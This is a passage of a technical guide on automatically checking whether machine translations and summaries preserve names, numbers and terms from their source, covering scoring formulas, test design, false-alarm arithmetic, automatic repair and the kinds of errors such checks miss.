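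Alignment finds the words that correspond to a source term, but it doesn't show that they are right, so the check still has to test whether each pair matches. If a French translation of the Eastvale record names Northgate Hospital instead of Eastvale Hospital, an aligner may well link the two names, because both refer to hospitals and appear in the same place in the sentence.

In *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation*, Dahan, Peng and colleagues (2026) combined alignment with a glossary of 1,642 language-technology concepts to study how four open models translated 32 research papers and 10 conference talks from English into French. Their program first finds the glossary terms in the English text, including variants such as "translation system" for "automatic translation system". It then aligns the sentences, followed by the words within them. If the similarity between a term and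 its aligned words is below 0.8, GPT-4.1-mini picks out the translation instead, or returns nothing if the term is missing. The program then labels each translation as the glossary's term, a variant of it, or something outside the glossary, which may be a paraphrase, an omission or an error.

Exact matching would have found about 62% of the term occurrences that the program found, because many were variants. Matching dictionary forms, so that plurals count, would have found 82% in the papers and 87% in the talks. Nobody had marked every term by hand, so the program may have missed other occurrences.

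One of the researchers checked 100 alignments by hand and judged 96 correct. Three of the four errors picked the wrong word, such as "récolte" (harvesting) for "corpus". The fourth matched "automatic speech recognition" with only "reconnaissance de la parole", leaving out "automatic". In a preservation check, alignment errors like these would look like the translator's mistakes. With a sample of 100, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 90% to 98%. The sample also excluded every case where the program had found no translation, so it doesn't show how well the program detects omissions.

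Even with perfect alignment, the check needs a rule for which translations to accept. In the French version of one paper, one sentence translates "reported speech" as both "parole rapportée" and "discours rapporté", which are both standard. The French version of another paper translates "pitch" as "hauteur" for measured values and as "mélodique" in phrases about pitch patterns, although the glossary gives "tonie". A third keeps the acronym "RL" in one place and spells it out in others.

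These choices are common. In the human translations of the talks, 27.7% of the glossary terms were translated differently from the glossary. A check that accepted only the glossary's translations would flag all of them, and most are probably not errors. The figure for the papers was 18.5%, but much of their French text had been edited automatically, so this figure is weaker evidence about human translators.

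When Dahan and colleagues put the glossary into the prompt, all four models used its terms more often. But when translating the papers, the models became less likely to preserve variation in the source, such as by translating a shortened term with a shortened one. Uniform wording is right for trademarks and safety instructions, where Dahan and colleagues treat any departure from a prescribed term as an error. In other texts, the glossary may only be guidance. An operator could mark each glossary entry as compulsory or recommended, and have the check flag departures only from compulsory entries.

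### Rules based on capital letters and digits

Detecting name errors from surface clues, without alignment or lists of names, would be simpler. Kim and colleagues tested four rules based on such clues, including the two mentioned earlier, on errors that annotators had already marked in three language pairs. They used the annotators' labels to identify which errors concerned names.

| The rule reports a name error if | Precision, all pairs | Range across pairs |
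|---|---|---|
| The marked passage contains a capitalised word | 0.64 | 0.00–0.65 |
| The marked passage contains a capitalised word from the source | 0.26 | 0.15–0.32 |
| A capitalised source word is missing from the translation | 0.18 | 0.06–0.20 |
| The marked passage contains a digit or number word | 0.15 | 0.04–0.28 |

Kim and colleagues then asked whether they could use the rules to estimate the number of name errors in a language pair without labels. For each pair, they counted how often the rules fired on human translations and corrected the count using the rules' precision on the other two pairs.

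| Language pair | Times the rules fired | Estimated name errors | Name errors labelled by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 74 | 19.6 | 21 |
| English to Spanish | 35 | 8.1 | 15 |
| Hebrew to English | 21 | 0.0 | 55 |

The estimated total for Russian is close, but that doesn't mean the rules identified the right errors. For Hebrew, the rules fired 21 times and there were 55 errors, so they missed at least 34. Hebrew has no capital letters, so two of the four rules could never fire.

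Kim and colleagues conclude that surface evidence can't replace a comparison with the source. The experiment supports this for capital letters, digits and exact copies of words. It doesn't measure how well a full alignment check works, because the rules used no transliteration, aliases or embeddings. The rules also sorted errors that people had already found, whereas a preservation check has to find errors in unmarked text without flagging the correct names around them. The need to test each language pair separately still applies to preservation checks.

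## Turning matches into scores and decisions

Matching produces a list of pairs, plus any unmatched items from the output and the source. An operator can turn these results into a score, for example to compare two translation models, or into a decision about a single output. Scores are better for comparing models than for judging a single output, where an average can hide the one error that matters.

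### Source precision and source recall

*Source precision* is the share of the output's items that the source supports. *Source recall* is the share of the source's items that the output keeps.

source precision = output items with a partner / all output items

source recall = source items with a partner / all source items

Output B of the Eastvale example has five items: Northgate Hospital, 1,520 patients, Ana Ruiz, 40 mg and atorvastatin. Only the last three have a match among the record's ten items. Source precision is therefore 3/5 = 0.60, and source recall is 3/10 = 0.30.

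Nan and colleagues proposed source precision for names in summaries in 2021. Berezin and Batura (2023) used it with source recall in *Named Entity Inclusion in Abstractive Text Summarization*. Their system for summarising scientific papers had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.39. A translation that kept only 39% of the names would be useless, but a good summary may keep far fewer. In *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, Xiao and Carenini (2022) estimate that summaries written by people contain about 10% of the names in a set of news articles and 1.5% of those in a set of scientific papers. Recall is therefore more useful for summaries when it is calculated over a list of required items. If a safety officer requires the dose and the number of withdrawals, output B has a recall of 0.5 because it keeps one of the two.

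Scores from different checks are hard to compare. Nan and colleagues found that human-written summaries in two news collections had a source precision of 96.5% for CNN/Daily Mail and 79.0% for XSum, which has one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Xiao and Carenini report 80.4% and 39.9% for the same collections. Different matching rules probably explain much of the gap. Nan and colleagues used the partial matching described earlier, which accepts more names, and they ignored dates and numbers. Xiao and Carenini's formula compares two lists of extracted names, so it also counts a name as unsupported if the recogniser misses it in the source.

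The score for a set of outputs also depends on whether the operator averages the outputs' scores, which gives each output the same weight, or pools their items, which gives each item the same weight. If one output has a single item, which is wrong, and another has nine items, all correct, the average precision is 0.50 but the pooled precision is 0.90.

### Slot error rate

The *slot error rate* combines wrong, missing and added items in one number. Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (2000), in *Performance Measures For Information Extraction*, proposed it for comparing a program's extracted information with human labels. In a preservation check, the source items take the place of the labels:

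slot error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / source items

A substitution is a wrong item in place of a right one, a deletion is a missing item, and an insertion is an extra item that replaces nothing. Output B has two substitutions, Northgate for Eastvale and 1,520 for 1,250. It also has five deletions (March 2025, 840, 410, placebo and 18) and no insertions, so its slot error rate is (2 + 5 + 0)/10 = 0.70.

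This calculation requires the check to count "Northgate Hospital" as a substitution for "Eastvale Hospital". A check that only lists unmatched items would count seven deletions and two insertions, for a rate of 0.90. The rate can also exceed 1, for example if an output omits every source item and adds new ones.

Makhoul and colleagues wanted an alternative to F1, which counts each deletion or insertion as only half an error. Output B has an F1 of 0.40, so its error by that measure is 0.60 rather than 0.70. In three extraction tests from 1995, they found that errors calculated from F1 were about 30% lower than the slot error rate.

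The slot error rate suits translations, where a missing item is usually a mistake, but it can be misleading for summaries. If a check accepts "two-thirds" as a form of 840 out of 1,250, output A has no wrong items and seven deletions. Its rate is 0.70, the same as for output B, which names the wrong hospital. Output C has the lowest rate, 0.60, although it swaps the two treatment groups.

Makhoul and colleagues allow different weights for different types of error. An operator who checks summaries could give deletions a weight of zero unless the missing item is on the required list. If nothing is on that list, the rate falls to 0 for output A and 0.20 for output B. Output C also gets 0, as it would under any weighting, because it has no unmatched items.

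### When one item should block an output

Suppose a leaflet for patients contains 50 items and one is wrong, a dose of 400 mg instead of 40 mg. Its source precision is 49/50 = 0.98, so an operator who releases everything above 0.95 would release it. Requiring a score of 1 would stop it, but would also stop every leaflet with a harmless mismatch, such as an unusual abbreviation of a hospital's name.

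A better rule is to block an output for a single unmatched item, whatever the average, if an error in that type of item could do serious harm and the check is rarely wrong about it. Doses and account numbers usually meet both conditions, the second because a check can match them strictly. A patient's name in another script may be just as important, but checking it will raise more false alarms, so a person should look at the mismatch before the system rejects the output. A missing item can also justify blocking if it is on the required list.

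*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system for writing damage reports on medical devices that uses both hard stops and warnings. Before the language model writes anything, the system checks the user's input. It stops if a required field fails its check, but too many mismatches overall may lead only to a warning. After the model writes the text, the system compares dates, identifiers and numbers exactly, and freer statements by similarity of meaning. It sends unresolved cases to the user for correction. The system detected over 83% of the fabrications in structured items such as dates and identifiers.

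Blocking matters most when a text passes through several stages. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026) halt their system for writing medical papers whenever a check fails, because each later stage treats the earlier text as correct. For example, if a summary of the Eastvale record wrongly gives 1,520 patients and another model translates it, a check that compares the translation only with the summary will miss the error. The check should compare every later version with the original record as well.

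### A composite score for summaries

*CHI*, the Composite Hallucination Index by Katwe and colleagues, combines separate scores for names, quantities and relations (who did what to whom). It takes their harmonic mean:

*CHI* = 3 / (1/names + 1/quantities + 1/relations)

The harmonic mean of several scores is low if any one of them is low. In one example from Katwe and colleagues, a summary gives revenue growth as 18% when the source gives 12%. They report scores of 0.92 for names, 0.89 for relations and 0.36 for quantities. The harmonic mean of these scores is about 0.60, while an ordinary average would be 0.72.

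The names score compares the source, the output and a reference summary. It has five parts, two that raise the score (*EF* and *PH*) and three that lower it (*NH*, *OF* and *LF*):

names = (e^*EF* + e^*PH*) / (e^*EF* + e^*PH* + e^*NH* + e^*OF* + e^*LF*)

The last column of the table gives the value of each part when all three texts contain exactly the same names.

| Part | What the printed formula measures | Same names in all three texts |
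|---|---|---|
| *EF* | Overlap between source, reference and output | 1 |
| *PH* | Overlap between reference and output | 1 |
| *NH* | Share of the output's names found in neither other text | 0 |
| *OF* | Overlap between source and output | 1 |
| *LF* | Reference names that are absent from the source or present in all three texts, divided by the number of names in the reference plus the output | 0.5 |

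Every part lies between 0 and 1. The score is highest when *EF* and *PH* are 1 and the other parts are 0, which gives 2e/(2e + 3), or about 0.64. The reported names score of 0.92 therefore can't come from this formula. The quantity formula has the same form, so it can't produce the 0.95 reported in another example. The relations formula has four parts that lower the score, which limits it to 0.58, well below the reported 0.89. Either the printed formulas contain mistakes or Katwe and colleagues calculated the examples in another way.

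Two of the parts also don't match their descriptions. Katwe and colleagues describe *OF* as a penalty for source names that the reference leaves out, but the formula penalises every name that the output shares with the source. They describe *LF* as a penalty for reference names missing from the output, but its value increases when the output keeps reference names.

Because of these mistakes, the formula gives a slightly higher score to an output whose names are all fabrications, by the definition used here, than to one whose names all appear in the source. If the source, reference and output contain the same names, the score is 0.503. If the output and reference contain the same names but the source contains none of them, the score is 0.505.

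A score with the wrong scale could still put summaries in the right order, so its agreement with human ratings is a separate test. Katwe and colleagues used ratings of 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from the same 100 news articles. To compare systems, they averaged each system's scores over the 100 articles and correlated these averages with the systems' average ratings. They also correlated each summary's score with its consistency rating, which measures agreement with the source. The table includes MiniCheck, a trained detector that tests whether the source supports each sentence of a summary.

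| Score | Systems, average of all ratings | Systems, consistency | Single summaries, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CHI* | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Names only | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Relations only | 0.56 | 0.51 | not reported |
| Quantities only | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| MiniCheck | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The correlation of 0.66 is the highest in its column, but the average rating also covers coherence, fluency and relevance. The correlation with consistency is only 0.25, which could easily arise by chance with 16 systems. The relations score does better alone than as part of the index.

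For single summaries, *CHI* has almost no correlation with consistency, while MiniCheck's correlation is 0.38. These results suggest that *CHI* can help rank systems by general quality, but they don't support using it to decide whether to release a particular summary. *CHI* also needs a reference summary.

### Testing a check

Before using a check to make decisions, an operator should measure how often it flags faulty outputs (the *detection rate*) and how often it flags correct ones (the *false-alarm rate*). A good test uses planted errors, harmless edits and unmodified text:

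| Test text | Example | Right result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text with a planted error | 40 mg becomes 400 mg | Flag | Detection rate for that type of error |
| Correct text with a harmless edit | 1,250 becomes "twelve hundred and fifty" | Pass | False alarms caused by a change of form |
| Unmodified outputs from real use | A random sample of last week's summaries | A person decides | False-alarm rate and share of faulty outputs in practice |

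Each faulty copy should contain only one planted error, so that it is clear what the check has detected. Nam and colleagues put one known defect at a time into a copy of a medical manuscript or a small artificial text, then ran the relevant check on both the faulty and clean versions. The checks found all 27 defects and raised no false alarms on the clean versions.

This is a good way to confirm that each check works as intended, but a perfect result doesn't mean the checks would find every error in practice. Only three of the 27 defects were in the group that covers numbers, and 14 concerned writing style or program code. Nam and colleagues call the collection a challenge suite for known problems rather than a representative sample of errors. They don't report the share of flags that were correct, because that share depends on how many defects the tester chooses to plant.

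A test needs harmless edits as well as planted errors, because a check can do well on planted errors by flagging every change. *MemWM* (2026), a study of models that predict what happens next in text-based simulations, compared three ways of scoring the predictions. Exact matching would have looked perfect on planted errors alone, but it gave zero to every harmless paraphrase. A score based on shared words still averaged 0.925 after the researchers swapped objects, places or names, and 0.934 after they changed prices, identifiers and similar details. A score that compared the facts in each prediction gave 1.000 to the paraphrases and 0.151 to the swaps.

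Comparing each faulty text with its own correct version also helps. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites a test built from pairs of summaries with minimal differences. The metrics that best separated correct from faulty summaries overall were not always the most consistent within pairs. An operator who plans to set a score threshold needs good separation across all texts, because a new output has no corrected version to compare it with.

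Planted errors can differ from real ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models and other programs that look for fabricated citations. Its deliberately altered citations rarely had more than one defect, while fabricated citations from published papers usually had several. A citation with several defects gives a check more chances to detect it, but real errors can also be of a type that nobody thought to plant.

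Real text also contains more legitimate variation than most testers would think to include. When Nam and colleagues compared 136 numerical claims from three manuscripts with the tables of results, 74 (54%) matched a value exactly. Another 48 were partial matches, such as rounded or derived values, and 14 could not be traced to a table. A check that accepted only exact matches would have flagged 62 claims, most of them unnecessarily.

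The sample of correct text must be large enough to reveal uncommon false alarms. If a check raises no alarms on 30 correct outputs, its false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. After 300 correct outputs without an alarm, the rate is probably below 1%. For most checks, the operator should report results separately for each item type and language, because a good result on English numbers can hide a poor one on Arabic names.

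### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a check with a high detection rate can produce mostly false alarms if faulty outputs are rare. Suppose that a model writes 10,000 summaries, of which 2% are faulty. A check detects 95% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones:

- Of the 200 faulty summaries, it flags 190 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,800 correct summaries, it flags 490.

The check raises 680 flags, and only 190 of them (28%) are right. In general, if π is the share of faulty outputs, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

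share of flags that are right = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*a*)

In this example, better detection would hardly help. Even if the check found all 200 faulty summaries, only 29% of the summaries it flagged would be faulty. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to 66%. But a low rate is hard to achieve in long texts, because each item is another chance for a false alarm. To keep the rate at 5% for outputs with forty items, the check can wrongly flag only about one correct item in 780, assuming mistakes are independent.

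Tests often hide this problem because they contain many more errors than real use does. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector whose flags were right 100% of the time in a dataset where all the cases were true, and 91% of the time in one where 82% were. In a third dataset, where only 10.5% of the cases were true, 18.3% of its flags were right, far below the average of about 95% for the first two. The formula above predicted 17.7%.

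The results in *HALLMARK* show how much the choice of checker matters. More than half of the citations in its main test sets were fabricated. The table applies the measured rates to a collection in which only 2% are:

| Checker | Fabricated citations flagged | Valid citations flagged | Flags that would be right at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
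| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

Database searches helped GPT-5.1 find more fabricated citations but also made it flag more valid ones, so its flags would be no more reliable. The best result came from a rule-based program that passed only its uncertain cases to a language model. That result is probably too favourable, because the researchers developed the program alongside the test. Although these checkers judge whether a citation is genuine rather than whether an output agrees with its source, the same arithmetic applies to a preservation check.

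An operator can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how many outputs are faulty:

π = (share flagged − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

In the example, the check flags 6.8% of the summaries, so the estimate is (0.068 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 2%. But if the true false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply that only 0.9% were faulty. When errors are rare, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot, so it is safer to have people read a random sample of outputs.

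### Blocking and human review

A check with many false alarms can still save a lot of work. If a person needs two minutes to compare a summary with its source, reviewing all 10,000 would take 333 hours, while reviewing only the 680 flagged summaries would take about 23. Reviewers who made no mistakes would find 190 of the 200 faulty summaries. The other 10 would be released with their errors because the check didn't flag them.

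Blocking all 680 without review would stop the same 190 faulty summaries, along with 490 correct ones. This makes sense only if releasing a faulty summary does at least 2.6 times (490/190) as much harm as withholding a correct one. A faulty summary in a news digest may not do that much more harm. Faulty dosage instructions could do far more, but withholding correct instructions could also hurt a patient, so delaying them for review is usually better than blocking them permanently.

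Reviewers need the unmatched item and the closest passage in the source as well as a score. A score such as "source precision 0.60" doesn't show which item failed to match, but reviewers can check "Northgate Hospital; the source has Eastvale Hospital" in seconds. The operator can also use their decisions to improve the check, for example by adding an abbreviation to the list of aliases if reviewers keep accepting it.

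### Automatic repair

A system can also send the errors back to the model and ask for a new version. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested this on explanations of credit card recommendations. A conventional program chooses the best one to three cards for a customer's spending, and a language model explains the choice in a series of claims. With each claim, the model has to list the records, names and numbers it has used. Four checks, called gates, then examine these lists:

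1. **Evidence.** Every record that the claim cites must exist.
2. **Names.** Every listed name must be on a list of allowed names.
3. **Numbers.** Every listed number must exactly match an allowed string of characters, apart from the whole numbers 0 to 3, which are always allowed.
4. **Claim type.** The claim must cite the right kind of record. For example, a claim that a card is worth its annual fee must cite the record that calculates when the fee pays for itself.

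The system removes any claim that fails a gate. The version with repair first sends the model up to ten error messages and prompts it for a corrected list of claims. It keeps whichever list has fewer failing claims, then removes any claims in it that still fail.

Gupta combined 50 spending profiles, three customer goals and three models to make 450 matched pairs of explanations. In each pair, the model wrote one explanation with all the evidence and one with only a short summary of the recommendation. The table gives the results with all the evidence, for 150 explanations per model:

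| Model | Number errors before repair | Claims that passed, before and after repair | Passing claims per explanation, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 388 | 19.7%, 28.0% | 1.60, 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 182 | 40.1%, 41.3% | 4.29, 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 52.1%, 54.3% | 7.15, 6.67 |

One round of repair increased the share of passing claims for GPT-4o-mini and, slightly, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The change for Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. A second round, which Gupta tried only with Sonnet, brought no clear improvement.

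Repair did not clearly increase the number of passing claims. The number fell for Sonnet and Llama, and the small rise for GPT-4o-mini could be chance. Dividing the number of passing claims by the pass rate gives the total number of claims per explanation, which fell from about 8.1 to 6.2 for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.7 to 12.3 for Sonnet. The rule for choosing between the two lists may contribute to this drop, because a shorter list has fewer chances to fail. Gupta therefore recommends reporting the pass rate together with the number of passing claims.

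After repair, all 841 of Sonnet's failing claims broke the claim-type rule, and only one also had a number error. In a smaller rerun with all three models, 138 of 139 claims that broke this rule cited a record of the wrong kind. For example, a claim about a fee might cite the record that shows which card is best for restaurants. Such a claim could still be true, so the low pass rates do not mean that half of Sonnet's explanations were fabricated.

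Some number errors were also only differences in format. The number gate compares characters rather than values, so it rejects 2400.0 when the allowed form is 2400.00. Gupta asked three people to judge 25 claims without seeing the gates' decisions. All three accepted four claims that the gates had rejected mainly because of such differences. Normalising the numbers before comparing them would remove these false alarms.

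The gates can also pass claims they should reject, because they examine only the model's lists, not the sentences. One claim that passed mentioned "general purchases", which was not an allowed name, but the model had left its lists empty, so the gates had nothing to check. A model can therefore pass more easily by listing less. A preservation check that extracts items from the finished text avoids this problem.

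Removing failed claims can leave little or nothing to read. After repair, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no passing claims, compared with 1.3% of Sonnet's. Gupta suggests requiring a minimum number of claims and using a fixed template when an explanation has fewer. In a translation, removing a sentence is rarely acceptable because it creates an omission.

Repair can cause similar problems in free text. A model could correct output B by writing, "A hospital enrolled patients, and Ana Ruiz gave some of them 40 mg of atorvastatin." Source precision rises from 0.60 to 1.00, but source recall stays at 0.30, and the reader still doesn't know which hospital it was or how many patients enrolled. The model could also replace 1,520 with 840, which occurs in the record but is not the number enrolled. An error message that gives the right value, such as "the source has 1,250 patients enrolled",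 makes both outcomes less likely.

After any repair, the system should check the whole new text against both the source and the list of required items, because the model may have changed items that were correct before. Repair produced only small gains in Gupta's test, so one attempt is a reasonable limit before the system sends the output to a person.

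## Errors that a preservation check misses

In output C, 410 patients receive atorvastatin and 840 receive a placebo. The Eastvale record has these numbers the other way round, but the check passes the output because every item in it has a match in the source. A stricter matching rule wouldn't help, because the items themselves are right.

### Why comparing items can't detect a swap

A basic check reduces each text to a set of items and compares the sets. For output C, the set is {410, atorvastatin, 840, placebo}. The correct sentence, "840 received atorvastatin and 410 a placebo", gives the same set, so any score that compares this set with the source's is the same for both sentences. The problem grows with the number of groups. There are 120 ways to assign five counts to five groups of patients, and the check passes all of them, although only one is right.

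Swaps can also involve words that the check doesn't extract. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examines summaries of reports on operations to remove blood clots from brain arteries. Naming the wrong side of the body accounted for 44.74% of the fabrications. Adding "left" and "right" to the glossary would catch this error when a report mentions only one side, but a summary that swaps the two would still pass if the report mentions both.

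### Other errors that leave the items unchanged

Suppose the record has two more sentences: "Luis Ruiz, a pharmacist, prepared the tablets. Staff must not give atorvastatin to pregnant patients." Each output in the table is wrong, even though every name, number and glossary term in it comes from the record.

| Error | Output |
|---|---|
| Changed verb | "18 died." |
| Invented cause | "18 withdrew because of the atorvastatin." |
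| Removed negation | "Staff must give atorvastatin to pregnant patients." |
| Weakened obligation | "Staff should not give atorvastatin to pregnant patients." |
| Dropped condition | "Staff must not give atorvastatin to patients." |
| Wrong person | "Luis Ruiz prepared the tablets, and he gave 840 patients 40 mg of atorvastatin." |
| Invented claim | "Ana Ruiz received a placebo at Eastvale Hospital." |

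Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted summary errors into seven types and illustrated each with a faulty summary of a short text about vaccines for Ebola and COVID-19. Six of the seven examples contain only names and numbers from that text. One of them dates the approval of the Ebola vaccine to 2014, the year of the outbreak in the original. Another puts the trials before the sequencing of the virus's DNA, reversing the original order. A preservation check would flag only the claim that China had started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, because the original text never mentions China.

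A small change to a verb can turn a forecast into a statement of fact. In an example from *InFi-Check* (2026), cinema takings in 2023 "should still reach" $9 billion in the source but "reached" it in the altered version. The year and the amount are the same in both. *Mycelium* (2026) compares the error categories of different studies. One set, for summaries of conversations, has a separate category for errors of tense and modality (the use of words such as "must", "should" and "may").

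*LongNovel* (2026), a test based on summaries of novels, covers three kinds of causal error: linking unrelated events, reversing cause and effect, and giving the wrong reason for something that did happen. A prompt in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten errors to look for in financial summaries, including invented causes, merged claims and missing qualifiers. Only two of the ten, wrong numbers and fabricated details, would usually add a new name, number or term to the output.

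### Conclusions that are too broad

A summary can also drop the conditions that limit a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B turned this into a claim that dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment for young people with the disease. The claim adds no name or number, so a check would catch the missing limits only if its list of required items included the doses or the 26 weeks.

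Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as too broad if it drew a general conclusion, used the present tense for a past result or made a recommendation when the original did none of these. When simply asked to summarise 100 medical abstracts, models produced such summaries at rates from 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 71% for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies lowered the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 8%, but raised it from 48% to 61% for ChatGPT-4o and from 29% to 67% for DeepSeek.

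These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The definition is also strict. "Coffee does not increase" an irregular heartbeat is broader than "coffee did not increase" it, but few readers would be misled. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that the evidence can justify a general conclusion, and they tested only whether the summary went further than its source.

### Omitted text that contains no items

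A translation can lose a whole sentence without losing any of the names, numbers or terms that a preservation check looks for. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita et al., 2023) contains translations by NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model, in which professional translators marked omissions and unrelated additions. The Spanish translation of one English passage keeps a sentence about how the discovery of a tomb in 1922 made its owner famous, but drops the next sentence, which says that the tomb, unlike many others, had escaped robbers. The passage's only number, 1922, survives, so a preservation check would not detect the omission. A check would catch the omission in another passage, where the Chinese translation drops the 5–3 score of an ice hockey match.

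The study covers 18 translation directions, with 144 to 197 sentence pairs in each. At least 17% of the translations in every direction contained an omission. This figure doesn't estimate how often the model omits text in ordinary use, because Dale and colleagues picked only about a quarter of the pairs at random and chose the rest with methods that favoured translations likely to contain errors. Some omissions are harmless, such as dropping "in a way" from a sentence about televisions made in a way to please the public.

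Dale and colleagues found omissions harder to detect than unrelated additions. Their best method, which needs access to the translation model's internals, measured how much each source word contributed to the translation. Given two translations with different degrees of omission, it ranked them correctly about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler safeguard is to align the sentences of the two texts and flag any source sentence without a counterpart. That would catch the missing sentence about the tomb, but not a missing "unless" clause.

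### How common these errors are

The most detailed recent counts come from medicine. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 12,999 sentences in notes on medical consultations. Two doctors compared each sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found 191 sentences (1.47%) with unsupported content:

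| Type of error | What happens | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The note adds information that is not in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | The note denies a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | The note mixes unrelated topics | 33 |
| Causality | The note gives a cause that the transcript does not support | 20 |

The last three types make up 57% of the errors, and none of them requires a new name or number. A fabrication may not contain one either, since a note could simply add "advised to rest". The reviewers judged 44% of the 191 errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. They also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences, and considered 286 of these omissions serious.

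The overall rate may be unusually low. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of reported rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for a company that develops such software, tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on a small set of mock consultations and used the same 25 in most experiments. The mix of error types could differ in real consultations or with a newer model.

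Older counts are less useful for this question. Pagnoni and colleagues had people label 2,250 news summaries and found errors in 43% of those from one collection and 92% of those from another. Wrong entities were among the two most common error types in both collections. But this category includes names that the article never mentions, which a check can catch, and names in swapped roles, which it can't.

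The type of source also matters. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which covers summaries of whole books, 95% of the errors were unsupported additions. The other 5% distorted something in the book, and just over half of these concerned relations. A preservation check can miss an addition made up entirely of items that appear in the book, such as an invented quarrel between two of its characters.

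Katwe and colleagues divide the errors in summaries from four fields into relations, quantities and names:

| Field | Relations | Quantities | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 51.8% | 19.8% | 28.4% |
| Legal | 48.9% | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| News | 42.5% | 19.3% | 38.2% |
| Financial | 35.7% | 39.2% | 25.1% |

Relation errors are the largest group in every domain except finance. However, Katwe and colleagues don't explain who assigned the errors to the three types, or how. They describe three annotators who rated each summary for all three types, but write in their ethics statement that they collected no new human data. Some of the summaries contained planted errors, including inverted relations. The three types add up to 100% in each row, so the table has no separate category for a removed negation or a dropped condition. These percentages can't show how many errors a preservation check would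 miss in real use.

An operator can get a better estimate by having reviewers label errors in a sample of the system's outputs. For each error, they record whether it added, changed or removed an item that the check extracts. With 100 randomly chosen errors, the estimated share that leave these items unchanged would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

### Binding numbers to events

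The check can catch output C if it compares complete statements instead of separate items. It has to bind each number to its unit, the people or things it describes, and the event:

| Text | Number | Counted | Event | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 840 | patients | received | atorvastatin, 40 mg |
| Source | 410 | patients | received | placebo |
| Output C | 410 | patients | received | atorvastatin |
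| Output C | 840 | patients | received | placebo |

For the atorvastatin group, the source has 840 and the output has 410, so the check flags the output, as it does for the placebo group. Binding also prevents many of the chance matches between unrelated numbers described earlier. The claim-type gate in *VERITYGATE* applies the same idea more loosely by requiring a claim to cite the right kind of record.

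The difficulty lies in filling in the table. The source sentence is "Ana Ruiz gave 840 of them 40 mg of atorvastatin and 410 a placebo." To extract the two source rows, a program has to work out that:

- "them" refers to the patients in the previous sentence;
- "Ruiz gave 840 of them" and "840 received" describe the same event;
- "410 a placebo" has no verb of its own and takes "gave" from earlier in the sentence;
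- 410 is a number of patients, although the noun is missing.

If the program doesn't infer the omitted verb in "410 a placebo", it has no source row for the placebo group, so the check flags a faithful output such as "410 received a placebo".

The format of the extracted statements can cause further errors. Katwe and colleagues use triples of subject, verb and object. A simple triple from this sentence is "Ana Ruiz, gave, 40 mg of atorvastatin", which has no place for the 840 patients. They also compare triples by similarity of meaning and accept any pair that scores at least 0.85 out of 1. This allows for rewording, but "410 received atorvastatin" and "840 received atorvastatin" differ only in the number and could pass as a match. It is safer to use similarity only for the verb and require the numbers to match under the rules for numbers.

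Suppose a program extracts each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently in the source and the output. A faithful statement then matches with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if wrong extractions never match. For an output with four faithful statements, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.81^4 ≈ 0.57

The check can avoid many false alarms about names by searching the source text directly, but this doesn't work for relations because the same relation can be worded in many ways.

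Early results with this approach were poor. Pagnoni and colleagues tested a program that extracted triples from the summary and the article and matched them. After they allowed for differences between systems and collections, its scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with human judgements. The correlation was 0.16 on the longer summaries and zero on the one-sentence summaries, which reword their articles more heavily. The best of the other methods reached only 0.27. Newer parsers may do better, but an operator should test them on faithful rewording as well as on planted swaps.

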